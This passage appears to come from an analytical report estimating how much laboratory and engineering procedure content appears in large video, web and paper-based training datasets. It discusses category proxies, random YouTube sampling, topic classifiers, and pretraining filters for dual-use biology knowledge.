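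Chen and colleagues appear to report no error rate from human checks of the labels. Their evidence of quality is that training on the data made a model better at recognising actions. On COIN, a separate set of instructional videos, its accuracy at naming individual steps rose from 12.1% to 43.3% after the main stage of training. The labels must therefore contain a good deal of correct information about steps, but those for a rare subject could still have many errors without affecting this score.

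Action100M could therefore make a direct count much less work, though it would not provide one by itself. An auditor could use the whole-video descriptions to pick out likely technical videos for a two-stage sample, which people would watch with the sound on. Watching 3,000 videos of average length would take about 325 hours, or eight working weeks for one person. The auditor could also divide the sample by the original HowTo100M categories, so that people watch enough videos from Subjects, Home Repairs and Cars to make a separate estimate for each.

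### What is still available

HowTo100M dates from 2019, and many of its videos have since disappeared from YouTube. Chen and colleagues retrieved transcripts for 72% of the videos they labelled, or roughly 860,000. This is probably the best guide to how much someone could still collect, though a video can remain online without a transcript. The videos with transcripts make up about 73% of the total running time, so long videos do not seem to have disappeared more often than short ones. It is unknown whether technical videos have disappeared more often than others.

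Kumar, Bhandari and Maragatham (2025) write in *Bridging Text and Video Generation* that HowTo100M's links and captions have been inaccessible since 23 February 2024. This is doubtful because they give the same date for WebVid-10M, a different collection whose links may have disappeared after a legal demand from the stock-footage company Shutterstock, and they name no such event for HowTo100M. The HowTo100M website also still has a download section.

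Anyone with the original subtitles and category labels could check how the losses affect an estimate by comparing the videos still online with those no longer available. The Action100M descriptions could also help with missing footage, since they cover nearly the whole collection, including videos without a retrievable transcript. The paper links to a public repository but does not state what share of the labels the repository contains.

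## LAION-BVD and other general YouTube collections

The HowTo100M team searched YouTube for practical tasks, but other teams collect videos on any subject, so technical procedures probably make up a much smaller share of their collections. The largest open collection of this kind is LAION-BVD, which Hochlehnert and colleagues released in August 2026. Its 80 million videos total 13.5 million hours, about 100 times the length of HowTo100M.

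Without a direct audit, the YouTube category each uploader chose is the closest proxy for the collection's laboratory and engineering content, though a rough one.

### From links to videos

Hochlehnert and colleagues searched every Common Crawl release available in March 2024 and found 4.7 billion candidate video links. They kept the 1.3 billion that pointed to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million videos and retrieved 80 million, of which 97.1% came from YouTube.

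Each of these steps could have changed the share of technical videos. For example, laboratory demonstrations that a university hosts only on its own website would be missing. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose which tenth of the 1.3 billion links to try, so the 80 million videos may not be a random sample of the full list. The 50 million failed downloads add the same kind of uncertainty as the dead links in LAION-400M.

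The team added no safety filter, so it did not deliberately remove any technical content. Downloads of videos that YouTube had already taken down would have failed.

### What the category shares show

The paper's text gives percentages for the three largest categories. The hours in this table assume that videos in every category have the average length of 10.1 minutes:

| Category | Share of videos | Videos | Hours at average length |
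|---|---|---|---|
| People & Blogs | 22% | 17.6 million | 3.0 million |
| Music | 13% | 10.4 million | 1.8 million |
| Entertainment | 10% | 8.0 million | 1.4 million |
| All others | 55% | 44.0 million | 7.4 million |

LAION's *Dataset Versions*, a list of the available downloads, still gives 10 million hours for the same 80 million videos. The paper's figure of 13.5 million hours is more plausible because it is consistent with the average video length.

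The categories most likely to contain technical procedures are Education, Science & Technology, and Howto & Style, which are all in the last row. Entertainment ranks third with 10%, so each of these categories can have at most about 10%, or about 8 million videos and 1.4 million hours. Together they can have at most about 30%, or 24 million videos. Their real shares are probably well below these limits, because YouTube has about 15 categories and the dozen or so outside the top three share the remaining 55%.

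One percent of LAION-BVD is 800,000 videos, or about 135,000 hours at average length, which is as much footage as all of HowTo100M.

LAION offers public metadata on a random sample of 2.4 million of the 80 million source videos. If the metadata include YouTube's categories, counting the videos in each category would give more exact shares, to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### Why uploaders' categories are weak proxies

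An uploader can choose only one category per video, and none of the choices is as specific as chemistry or engineering. These examples show how technical videos could be spread across the categories:

| Category | Technical videos it could include | Other videos it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | Building a circuit | Phone and gadget reviews |
| Education | A school titration | Language lessons |
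| Howto & Style | Repairing a tap | Make-up tutorials |
| Autos & Vehicles | Replacing a wheel bearing | Test drives |
| Entertainment | A spectacular chemistry demonstration | Talent shows |
| People & Blogs | Anything whose uploader kept the default | Family videos |

People & Blogs is the default, so a teacher who uploads a titration lesson without changing the setting puts it there.

There is good evidence that uploaders often leave videos in the wrong category. For *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew a random sample of public YouTube videos and classified some of them by hand. Their summary, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), reports that just under 13% of the sample was in the Gaming category, but nearly 30% of the hand-classified videos were about video games. Even if every video in the Gaming category belonged there, more than half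 of the gaming videos must have been in other categories. Uploaders' choices put almost 56% of videos in People & Blogs, compared with about 21% when classified by hand.

If uploaders miscategorize science videos as often as game videos, more than half of the science videos could be outside the expected categories. This is only a guess, because people who make lessons may choose categories more carefully than people who upload game clips.

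A large category can contain many technical videos even if they are rare within it. Suppose a category makes up 4% of LAION-BVD and 5% of its videos teach a technical procedure, while only 1% of the videos in People & Blogs do. The smaller category would contain 160,000 such videos, and People & Blogs would contain 176,000. An auditor who skipped People & Blogs because of its name would miss more than half of the technical videos in the two categories.

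### How to draw a random sample of YouTube

YouTube has no public list of its videos, and its search engine favours popular ones. Karkulahti and Kangasharju, in *Youtube Revisited*, compared a random sample with samples drawn from related-video links, particular categories and lists of recent uploads, and found that all three methods gave biased results.

McGrady and colleagues got around this by guessing addresses. Every YouTube video has an 11-character ID at the end of its address. If YouTube had a billion videos, a random ID would lead to one about once in 18.4 billion tries, according to *How big is YouTube?*, an account of the project. This means that there are about 18.4 quintillion possible IDs. Each has the same chance of being tried, so a video with no views is as likely to enter the sample as a worldwide hit. The success rate also gives an estimate of YouTube's size:

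number of videos ≈ possible IDs × (videos found / IDs tried)

The team estimated that YouTube probably had more than 13 billion public videos, so only about one in 1.4 billion possible IDs was in use.

Guessing video IDs became practical because the team found shortcuts that made it about 32,000 times as efficient. One shortcut relies on YouTube's IDs being case-sensitive while its search engine is not, so a search for an ID that contains eight letters can check up to 256 IDs at once. Even so, collecting a little over 10,000 videos took several months.

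*Counting YouTube Videos via Random Prefix Sampling*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, introduced a faster method. When an ID contains a hyphen, YouTube's search engine separately indexes the part before the hyphen, so a researcher can search for a random string of letters and find the videos whose IDs have that string before a hyphen. The sample is fair as long as the characters in an ID are unrelated to the video's content. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) found in *TubeStats and TokStats* that the results were close enough to those from guessing full IDs, and they can now draw a sample in a few hours.

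A sample of ten thousand videos is large enough to measure broad categories. But if 0.1% of YouTube videos taught a technical procedure, the sample would contain only about ten of them, and the roughly one thousand videos the team classified by hand would contain about one. The team found homework assignments and class lectures but did not report their share in its summary.

Zheng and colleagues' website, TubeStats, publishes the category shares of each new sample, so anyone with LAION-BVD's shares could compare the two. But new samples are becoming harder to collect because YouTube increasingly blocks automated requests, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to companies copying videos to train AI models.

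### How linked videos differ from the rest

A video can enter LAION-BVD only if someone linked to it on a web page that Common Crawl copied. The 1.3 billion links cover at most about a tenth of YouTube's 13 billion videos, and the 80 million downloaded videos are about 0.6% of them.

The linked videos are clearly not typical. People & Blogs makes up almost 56% of the random sample but only 22% of LAION-BVD. By these figures, a video in any other category was about 4.5 times as likely to end up in LAION-BVD as one in People & Blogs:

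(78% / 44%) / (22% / 56%) ≈ 4.5

The comparison is approximate because the random sample dates from 2022, LAION-BVD uses links from crawls up to 2024, and 3% of its videos come from other platforms. But these differences are probably too small to explain such a large gap.

A likelier reason is that most YouTube videos have few viewers. Only 13% of the random sample had more than 1,000 views, and 4.9% had none. Few people would link to a three-second clip of a ceremony or a recording of an online meeting. But a school website might link to a clear titration lesson, and a repair forum might link to a video on replacing a bearing. Technical procedures may therefore be more common in LAION-BVD than on YouTube as a whole, but no one seems to have measured this.

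LAION-BVD also differs from the random sample in language. About half of the LAION-BVD videos with a language tag are in English, compared with 32% of the videos in the random sample for which software could identify a language. Hindi accounts for 10.5% of the random sample but at most about 5% of the tagged videos in LAION-BVD, where Japanese ranks fourth with 5%.

This could lower LAION-BVD's Education share. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) compared random samples of English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian videos. According to Zheng and colleagues, the Hindi videos were much newer and shorter than the rest, and uploaders more often put them under education or entertainment. It isn't clear how many of the videos listed under education are really lessons, because early results from a follow-up study suggest that a larger proportion of Hindi videos are meant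 for friends, family or other small audiences.

An auditor could directly measure the effect of linking by checking which videos in a random YouTube sample appear in LAION's public list of links. In a sample of 10,000 videos, at most about 1,000 would be on the list. That is too few to count complete procedures, but enough to compare broad subjects such as science, games and music.

### What the captions can and can't show

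The captioned part of LAION-BVD has 55 million clips from 2.4 million videos. The clips total 168,000 hours, or 4.2 minutes per source video, compared with an average video length of 10.1 minutes in the full collection. Much of the difference is probably because the captioned part excludes long videos and nearly motionless clips, so the share of laboratory and technical procedures measured on the captioned clips may be too low for the full collection.

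The team checked the captions of 134 videos by hand. It judged 79.1% of them accurate, 18.7% broadly correct with a minor error, and 2.2% seriously wrong. Of the 28 captions with errors, 17 described the wrong action, 7 the wrong object and 4 the wrong scene. Wrong actions occurred in about 13% of all the captions checked, with a 95% range of 8% to 19%. These errors matter most to an auditor looking for procedures, because a caption that confuses pouring with stirring changes the step.

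The team did not record what the videos were about or whether any gave instructions, and 134 videos would be too few to measure rare content anyway. Even an accurate caption can omit the materials and amounts.

A similar check of 134 audio captions also found that 79.1% were accurate and 6.0% had serious errors. Five of the errors concerned what someone said. Even a correct audio caption is too short to contain a spoken method, so an auditor would need to transcribe the speech from the original videos.

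LAION-BVD also includes 300 million still frames, taken at scene changes. About 13% of the videos supplied just one frame, while just over half supplied nine or more. Experiments filmed by a fixed camera would probably supply very few, so they would make up a smaller share of the frames than of the videos.

Searching the frame captions for equipment would probably miss a lot. Hochlehnert and colleagues counted mentions of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include beakers. They found about 21 million in the frame captions and 141 million in an equal number of captions from DataComp, the image-caption collection. Part of the reason may be that the team asked the captioning model for a "very coarse" description. Fewer matches for "beaker" in LAION-BVD than in DataComp could therefore reflect vaguer captions instead of fewer beakers.

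### InternVid, HD-VILA-100M and YT-Temporal-180M

Three older general collections also take their videos from YouTube. Hochlehnert and colleagues list their sizes but not their subjects. The average clip lengths here follow from the hours and the number of clips:

| Collection | Videos | Hours | Clips | Average clip | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVid | 7.1 million | 760,300 | 234 million | 11.7 seconds | Captions written by AI models |
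| HD-VILA-100M | 3.3 million | 371,500 | 103 million | 13.0 seconds | Automatic transcripts |
| YT-Temporal-180M | 6 million | not listed | 180 million | not listed | Automatic transcripts |
| LAION-BVD, captioned part | 2.4 million | 168,000 | 55 million | 11.0 seconds | Captions written by AI models |

LAION-BVD's category shares can't be used as estimates for the other three collections. Karkulahti and Kangasharju's results suggest that two collections from the same site can differ a good deal just because their builders found the videos differently.

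The kind of text also affects what a search would find. In HD-VILA-100M and YT-Temporal-180M, a search of the transcripts could find a teacher explaining a titration. In InternVid and the captioned part of LAION-BVD, a search would find the same lesson only if a model had recognised the experiment and named it in the caption. The same video could count as technical in one collection and not in another.

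HD-VILA-100M may be the most useful of the three to audit, because several later collections, including Panda-70M, Koala-36M and VAST-27M, take their videos from it. If an auditor published the IDs of HD-VILA-100M's technical videos, other researchers could check how many each later collection kept.

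## Web pages sorted by subject and format

Researchers have sorted the pages in text collections in far more detail than those in MMC4 or OBELICS. The text collections also draw on Common Crawl, so the results offer another proxy for illustrated pages. The most useful systems label subject and format separately, which separates a chemistry tutorial from a news story about a chemical company.

### How a small classifier labels a whole crawl

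In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a system that assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They applied it to 200 billion tokens of cleaned English text from Common Crawl. Sorting by website was impractical because 14.7 million of the sites had 1,000 documents or fewer. Labeling every page with a large language model would have been extremely expensive, so they used one to label a sample and trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels.

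The large model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, received each page's address and text, the 24 categories in random order, and five worked examples of difficult cases. A model with 8 billion parameters labelled a million pages in the same way. The small classifier, which has 140 million parameters, trained first on those million labels and then on 80,000 better labels from the large model. It then labelled the whole corpus.

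The team tested the classifier on pages where the large model was at least 75% confident in its answer, which excluded the harder pages (14% for topic and 21% for format). The classifier chose the same topic as the large model 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with people.

Tutorials make up only 3.6% of the corpus, so pages with the wrong format label may outnumber tutorials by more than two to one. An auditor would have to measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for tutorials before relying on the 3.6% figure.

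### Shares by subject and by format

Wettig and colleagues publish the shares for the cleaned corpus and for what remains after each of two common quality filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Each filter kept about 30 billion tokens from the highest-scoring pages. All shares are measured in tokens, so long pages count for more than short ones.

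| Category | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology (topic) | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Hardware (topic) | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Industrial (topic) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| The three topics together | 7.9% | 19.2% | 10.9% |
| Tutorial (format) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Academic Writing (format) | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

The 7.9% is a generous proxy for laboratory and engineering subjects because Science & Technology includes mathematics and statistics, Industrial includes farming and construction, and Hardware is mostly consumer electronics, probably with many phone reviews. Tutorials include recipes and do-it-yourself instructions. A company's troubleshooting guide for its own pump would come under Customer Support (0.8%) rather than Tutorials.

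The filters change these shares a lot. FineWeb-Edu, for example, nearly quadruples science and halves hardware.

Wettig and colleagues also grouped the pages automatically by similarity, without giving the program any categories. The groups matched the topics fairly well but hardly matched the formats. The topic models of MMC4 and OBELICS probably also capture format poorly.

### Why multiplying the shares is unsafe

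Science pages make up 4.1% of pages and tutorials make up 3.6%, so the share that are science tutorials could be anywhere from zero, if no science page is a tutorial, to 3.6%, if every tutorial is about science. If tutorials are as common in science as they are elsewhere, the share is 4.1% times 3.6%, or 0.15%.

The paper's cross-table doesn't give joint shares directly. For each topic and format it gives a score *s*, called normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when they always occur together:

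*s* = log( joint share / (topic share × format share) ) / log( 1 / joint share )

Solving for the joint share gives

joint share = (topic share × format share)^(1/(1 + *s*))

Most of the scores are close to zero, and Wettig and colleagues conclude that treating topic and format as independent is a good approximation overall. But for a small category, even a score close to zero allows a wide range of shares. Science tutorials would make up 0.27% of the corpus if *s* were 0.1 and 0.07% if it were −0.1, almost a fourfold difference.

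The estimate could be too high, because recipes probably make up a large part of the tutorials and leave less room for science. It could also be too low, because the format includes online school courses, many of which teach science.

WebOrganizer's *Corpus-200B*, the public release of the labelled pages, includes files that record how often each topic and format occur together, so the joint share can be calculated exactly. That share would still be a proxy for technical procedures, because it would include algebra lessons and omit laboratory methods published in research papers, which belong under Academic Writing.

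### Finer subjects in Essential-Web

WebOrganizer can't separate chemistry from the rest of science. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes a collection of 23.6 billion Common Crawl documents with much finer labels. The subject codes work like a library's decimal system, with three levels, such as science, mathematics and algebra. Other labels cover the type of page, the reader's expected education, technical correctness, and whether extraction lost any content. A document can also have a second subject, which suits a page on the chemistry of cooking.

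The labelling again took two steps. A model with 32 billion parameters labelled a sample, then a model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on those labels, labelled everything else. The second step alone used 512 processors for about a week.

Mathematics accounts for 116 million documents in *Essential-Web v1.0*, or 0.49% of the collection. The paper uses chemistry as its example of a subject that a researcher could select with a query written in under 15 minutes. Counting the results would give chemistry's share of a far larger set of pages than any topic model of MMC4 or OBELICS has covered. Adding the page-type label would narrow the count to tutorials, though some of these would only explain theory.

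### Extracting procedures from pages

In How2Everything, Chang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for procedures in 980,000 pages that WebOrganizer's classifier had labelled as tutorials, spread equally over 14 topics. GPT-4.1 checked whether each page contained a well-formed sequence of steps, which a subject label can't show. If a page did, GPT-4.1 extracted the goal and the steps. The process produced 351,162 procedures after several rounds of filtering and cost $5,717.

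This is a yield of about 36%, but it isn't a prevalence. Equal sampling gives religion as many pages as food, whatever their real shares of the web, and Chang and colleagues don't appear to publish separate yields for each topic. They do give yields for six page formats. The table combines these with Wettig and colleagues' shares to estimate how much web text is on pages that contain a procedure of any kind:

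| Format | Share of web text | Pages with a procedure | Estimated share of web text on such pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 34.5% | 7.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 86.9% | 3.1% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 33.7% | 2.2% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 29.2% | 0.8% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 49.0% | 0.4% |
| Total | 40.2% | | 15.7% |

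Multiplying is safer here because each yield comes from pages of that format. The result is still rough, since it applies a yield per page to a share of tokens and the mix of topics is artificial. But it suggests that blogs contain more procedures in total than tutorials, because there are so many blogs. An audit limited to tutorial pages could miss most of the procedures on the web.

Only a small part of the 15.7% can be technical. The published examples include a yoga sequence, a pork stew and the interpretation of an astrological chart. The science example is a method for calculating a particle's path and involves no laboratory work. The clearest engineering procedure, cutting a ridged pattern into metal on a lathe, is under Home & Hobbies, so a search limited to the science and industrial topics would miss it.

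The later filters probably remove laboratory methods more often than recipes. They reject procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, and procedures that depend on a particular product, as many laboratory protocols do. At that stage the yield falls to 24.5% for tutorials and 16.3% for academic writing. The main run ended with a higher yield, 36%, after more checks, and it is unclear why.

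Chang and colleagues also tested whether people agree on what makes a procedure unusable. Three trained annotators judged 200 procedures written by language models, and none of the procedures required specialist knowledge. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, up from 0.27 in early pilots. Agreement could be lower on laboratory methods unless the annotators know laboratory work.

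### Flagged, removed and hazardous

The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues produced some of the most precise percentages for technical text on the web, but they are easy to misread. The team built a blocklist by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. The first stage of the filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents cleared the flagged documents it classified as harmless.

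The team trained one model on data from which they had removed everything the blocklist flagged. For another, they used the classifier as well, but only on the data for the final phase of training:

| Training data | Flagged by the blocklist | Removed, blocklist only | Removed, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 8.42% | 8.42% | not used |
| Final phase | 9.36% | 9.36% | 4.96% |

The share of documents that are truly hazardous can't be worked out from the flagged and removed shares. It is probably far smaller, because the team chose to remove too much rather than too little, and because the filter targeted a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The team measured success with WMDP-Bio, a set of exam questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself, so even a filter that made no mistakes would remove many harmless documents. The filter could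 also miss some hazardous documents if they contained fewer than two of the listed terms.

The share of documents that the blocklist flagged isn't a good proxy for the amount of biology text either. It flagged 8.42% of documents in the main phase, about twice the 4.1% of text that WebOrganizer assigns to all of science and technology. The two figures use different units, but both come from versions of the same pool of web pages. Many of the flagged documents were probably about health, farming or the news.

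The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did poorly on the biology questions but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. But they could still use such knowledge when the prompt included it. These results show that the removed documents contained most of what the models would have learned about the subject, but not how many of those documents were needed to teach it.

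### Passages inside ordinary documents

All the shares so far count whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Their classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and the model either skipped these tokens during learning or saw a blank marker in their place.

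At every strictness tested, token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering but less biology ability. Among the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model.

The likely explanation is that a good deal of medical text sits in documents that are mostly about something else. A document filter has to either delete the whole document or leave the passage in. Rathi and Radford point to an earlier case in which the language model GPT-2 learned basic French from English web pages with only occasional French phrases. The evidence is indirect because the experiment compares trained models rather than counting how many ordinary documents contain such passages.

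Technical procedures may be scattered in the same way. A teacher's blog post about a school open day could include a short titration method, and WebOrganizer would label the page as a personal blog about education. If 20 of 1,000 equally long pages each devoted a tenth of their text to a procedure, procedures would appear on 2% of pages and make up 0.2% of tokens. A classifier that gives each page one label might well miss them all. On an illustrated page, the procedure could appear only in one photograph of a method sheet among ten pictures of the open day.

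### From text pages to illustrated pages

Requiring images can change how much of a dataset each subject makes up. MMC4 kept only about 28% of the documents in C4, its text-only source. If 4% of C4's documents were about science and 20% of those had usable images, science would make up 2.9% of MMC4. If 40% had usable images, it would make up 5.8%. No one appears to have published the percentage of documents kept for each subject or format.

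Tutorials probably survive more often than average, because people who write recipes or repair guides tend to photograph their work. Academic writing probably survives less often, since many of its pages are abstracts with no figures. Research would then make up a smaller share of illustrated pages, and household and workshop instructions a larger one. Some illustrated pages have very little text. WebOrganizer puts image galleries and video descriptions in its Truncated format, which holds just 0.9% of the tokens but could account for a much larger share of the images in an interleaved collection.

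Cleaning adds further differences. OBELICS deletes list items, so a numbered method that is complete in a text collection may lose its steps there. Subject shares are likely to carry over to illustrated pages better than format shares, because a page that has lost its steps usually still mentions its subject. As a rough guide, the 7.9% for science, industry and hardware might be wrong by a factor of two for illustrated pages, and the share of complete procedures could be off by much more.

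Measuring the shares directly would take little work. Wettig and colleagues have released their classifiers, including a version that needs only a page's text, so someone could run them on a random 100,000 documents from MMC4 and OBELICS. The text-only version is a little less accurate, matching the large model's format labels 88.9% of the time. People would also need to check a sample of the labels, especially in OBELICS, where a tutorial without its steps may no longer look like a tutorial.

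## Collections built from papers, textbooks and lectures

Some newer collections deliberately include scientific papers, PDF documents or recorded lessons, so science makes up a much larger share of them than of ordinary web pages. The share of technical procedures probably rises by less, because papers are mostly about results and many chemistry lessons never show an experiment.

### PDFs and preprints in MINT-1T

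*MINT-1T* (2024) describes a collection of about a billion interleaved documents with 3.4 billion images. Nearly all the documents are web pages, which the team extracted much as the OBELICS team did. The team also added PDFs linked from Common Crawl and papers from arXiv, a free archive of preprints in fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science.

| Part | Documents | Share of documents | Text tokens | Share of tokens | Tokens per document |
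|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1,029.4 million | 97.6% | 922 billion | 90.0% | 900 |
| PDFs | 24.0 million | 2.3% | 93 billion | 9.1% | 3,900 |
| arXiv papers | 0.87 million | 0.1% | 9 billion | 0.9% | 10,300 |

To compare subjects, the team used a topic model with 200 topics and had GPT-4 assign each topic to a broad field. Most of the PDFs came under science, and most OBELICS documents under the humanities and social sciences. But a PDF classed as science could be a laboratory manual, a conference programme or something else.

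PDFs may preserve procedures better than OBELICS does, because their numbered steps are ordinary text, not HTML list items. But the software sometimes reads straight across a two-column page, which would join part of one step to part of another. The team also dropped PDFs of more than 50 pages, probably including many equipment manuals and textbooks. It removed tables from the arXiv papers, along with any quantities in them.

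### Video frames and transcripts in OmniCorpus

*OmniCorpus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is about twice as large, with 2.2 billion documents and 8.6 billion images. It combines 988 million pages from Common Crawl, 1.2 billion from Chinese websites and 10 million documents made from YouTube videos. The videos come from HowTo100M and three general video collections. Each YouTube document consists of still frames and a transcript of the speech.

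The YouTube part makes up 0.5% of the documents but about a quarter of the images, because each document has 210 frames on average. If each document covers one video, HowTo100M accounts for at most about 12% of this part.

The transcripts make the speech searchable, but a model may see few of the frames. In one training test, Li and colleagues kept six evenly spaced frames from each document, so at least four steps of a ten-step experiment would have had no picture.

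The first stage of filtering OmniCorpus's web pages removed 47% of documents, and the next removed 80% of the rest. Removing duplicates then cut what remained by about 90%, leaving roughly one page in a hundred. Unlike OBELICS, OmniCorpus can store lists, so numbered steps are more likely to survive. Some of its rules remove very short paragraphs, as in OBELICS, and paragraphs with a high proportion of numbers. The team tested many of its rules on 1,000 documents and found that the one on numbers never removed good text, but a sample of that size would probably contain very few laboratory methods.

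Li and colleagues also checked 200 of the Common Crawl documents by hand. Of the 405 images in these documents, 22.7% contained structured text, whereas the OBELICS team found such images in 5% of documents. Li and colleagues probably used a broader definition, since they classed about seven in ten of the images with any writing as containing structured text. They did not record how many images showed instructions.

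### PIN's largest topic

*PIN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a format for "knowledge-intensive" documents that stores each one both as text with images and as pictures of whole pages. The first release, PIN-14M, has 14 million samples. In a topic model of 100,000 of them, the largest topic is "Technology and Quality", at 12.54%.

The topic's top words are "new, system, use, used, quality, power, design, high, time, range", which would suit a product advertisement at least as well as an engineering manual, so its large share is weak evidence of technical material. The topic with the next most technical name, "Digital Technology" (8.60%), has words such as "game", "click" and "app". "Health and Research" (5.28%) includes "research" and "water" but no laboratory equipment. The 20 shares add up to 84% instead of 100%, so the figures may contain an error.

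About 11 million of the 14 million samples come from OBELICS and MMC4, and another 2.6 million are pages of books without pictures. Only 99,157 samples, or 0.7%, are papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Wang and colleagues also prepared more than a million arXiv papers but left them out of this release. The percentage somewhat understates the share of papers, because a whole paper counts as one sample, and so does a single page of a book.

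### A textbook made from teaching videos

*2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes a collection made entirely from teaching videos. The team used GPT-4o to list 3,915 topics in six subjects, searched YouTube for each topic and kept the top 50 results. After removing duplicates and unsuitable videos, the team had about 160,000. It then used two language models to screen the transcripts and dropped videos that both rejected as off topic, thin in content or badly transcribed. The remaining 75,000 videos total 22,697 hours.

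Engineering accounts for 4,096 of these hours and chemistry for 2,643. The rest are mathematics (4,423), computer science (4,354), earth science (3,670) and physics (3,511). Chemistry's share depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Chemistry | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Topics searched | 410 (10.5%) | 810 (20.7%) |
| Videos | 4,500 (6.0%) | 13,000 (17.3%) |
| Hours | 2,643 (11.6%) | 4,096 (18.0%) |
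| Extracted frames | 490,000 (7.4%) | 1.15 million (17.5%) |
| Transcript tokens | 15 million (5.8%) | 43.3 million (16.8%) |
| Training samples | 32,000 (5.2%) | 98,000 (16.1%) |

Chemistry's share of the hours is twice its share of the videos because its videos average 35 minutes, compared with 18 for the whole collection. Together, the two subjects make up 31% of the topics searched and 30% of the hours, so the shares mostly reflect the list of topics, just as HowTo100M's shares reflect WikiHow's articles.

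Most of the lessons probably explain ideas instead of demonstrating procedures. The topics range from primary to middle school, and the paper's chemistry example is a lesson on atoms, molecules and compounds. Another example is a lesson on groundwater, which a search for laboratory equipment would count because the narrator fills a beaker with marbles, sand and water to explain how rain soaks into soil.

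The filters also favour slides, blackboards and animations. The team cut each video into clips of 10 to 20 seconds, had a model caption each one, and discarded the pictures when the caption had too little in common with the speech. If a teacher explained the theory of acids while filling a burette, the collection might keep the explanation without the pictures of the burette.

In a hand check of 100 samples, 415 of the 1,421 images (29%) were "natural scenes", the type most likely to include an experiment. Twenty-five of the samples were on engineering and none were on chemistry. With chemistry at 5.2% of samples, a random draw of 100 would miss it only about once in 200 tries. Either the draw was not random, or some videos that the team found by searching for chemistry are about something else, in which case 2,643 hours is an overestimate.

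### Figures from biomedical papers

*BIOMEDICA* (Lozano, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains 24 million figures with their captions, extracted from all 6 million articles in the openly licensed part of PubMed Central. It is the only one of these collections with a breakdown by type of image.

| Type of image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plots and charts | 12.4 million | 51.5% |
| Illustrative diagrams | 2.9 million | 12.1% |
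| Microscopy | 2.5 million | 10.5% |
| Clinical imaging | 1.9 million | 8.0% |
| Chemical structures | 1.1 million | 4.7% |
| Immunoassays | 0.9 million | 3.8% |
| Tables | 0.6 million | 2.7% |
| Tools and materials | 0.3 million | 1.1% |
| Five other types | 1.4 million | 5.7% |

Elsewhere the paper gives a higher share for plots and charts, 57%. By either count, most figures show experimental results. The closest category to laboratory equipment is "Tools and materials", and its 1.1% share is a rough proxy for the display level. Some diagrams may show the steps of a method, but the table doesn't count these separately.

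The labels are also coarse. A program sorted the images by appearance into 2,000 clusters of about 12,000 images each. Experts looked at images from each cluster and labelled the cluster by what most of those images showed. Every image then received its cluster's label, so a photograph of a centrifuge in a cluster of mostly clinical pictures would count as clinical. The whole "tools and materials" category equals only about 23 average-sized clusters, so labelling a few clusters differently would noticeably change its share.

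A model trained only on the image-caption pairs would see little of the articles' methods sections. Captions contain 2.8 billion tokens, about 4% of the 66.5 billion in the full articles. *Beyond Captions* (2026), which describes further training of a model on BIOMEDICA, adds the paragraphs that refer to each figure. These give the model more context, but many of them probably discuss results too.

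### Detailed footage of laboratory work

Two small research datasets consist almost entirely of laboratory procedures. *ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models understand experiments. The team started with about 15,000 videos from the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, which publishes filmed methods alongside peer-reviewed papers. A language model scored each transcript on five points, including whether it covered a whole experiment and whether it focused on the procedure. The team removed unusually short and long videos, and experts picked 30 in each of 13 disciplines.

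The resulting 390 videos last about eight minutes each, or 53 hours in total. The team divided them into roughly 10,000 clips of single actions and 3,500 longer stages, each with a list of its steps.

For *ProBio*, Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023) recorded a molecular biology laboratory with ten fixed cameras. They collected more than 700 hours of footage and removed stretches when nobody was working or when people were chatting or taking notes, which left 180.6 hours showing 13 common experiments. Detailed labels cover only 10.7 hours and identify which objects people handle and what they do with them, using 48 types of object and 21 verbs.

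ExpVid and ProBio together contain about 230 hours of video, compared with 134,472 hours in HowTo100M. Assuming an average of nine minutes each, the 15,000 journal videos would total about 2,250 hours, less than 0.02% of LAION-BVD.

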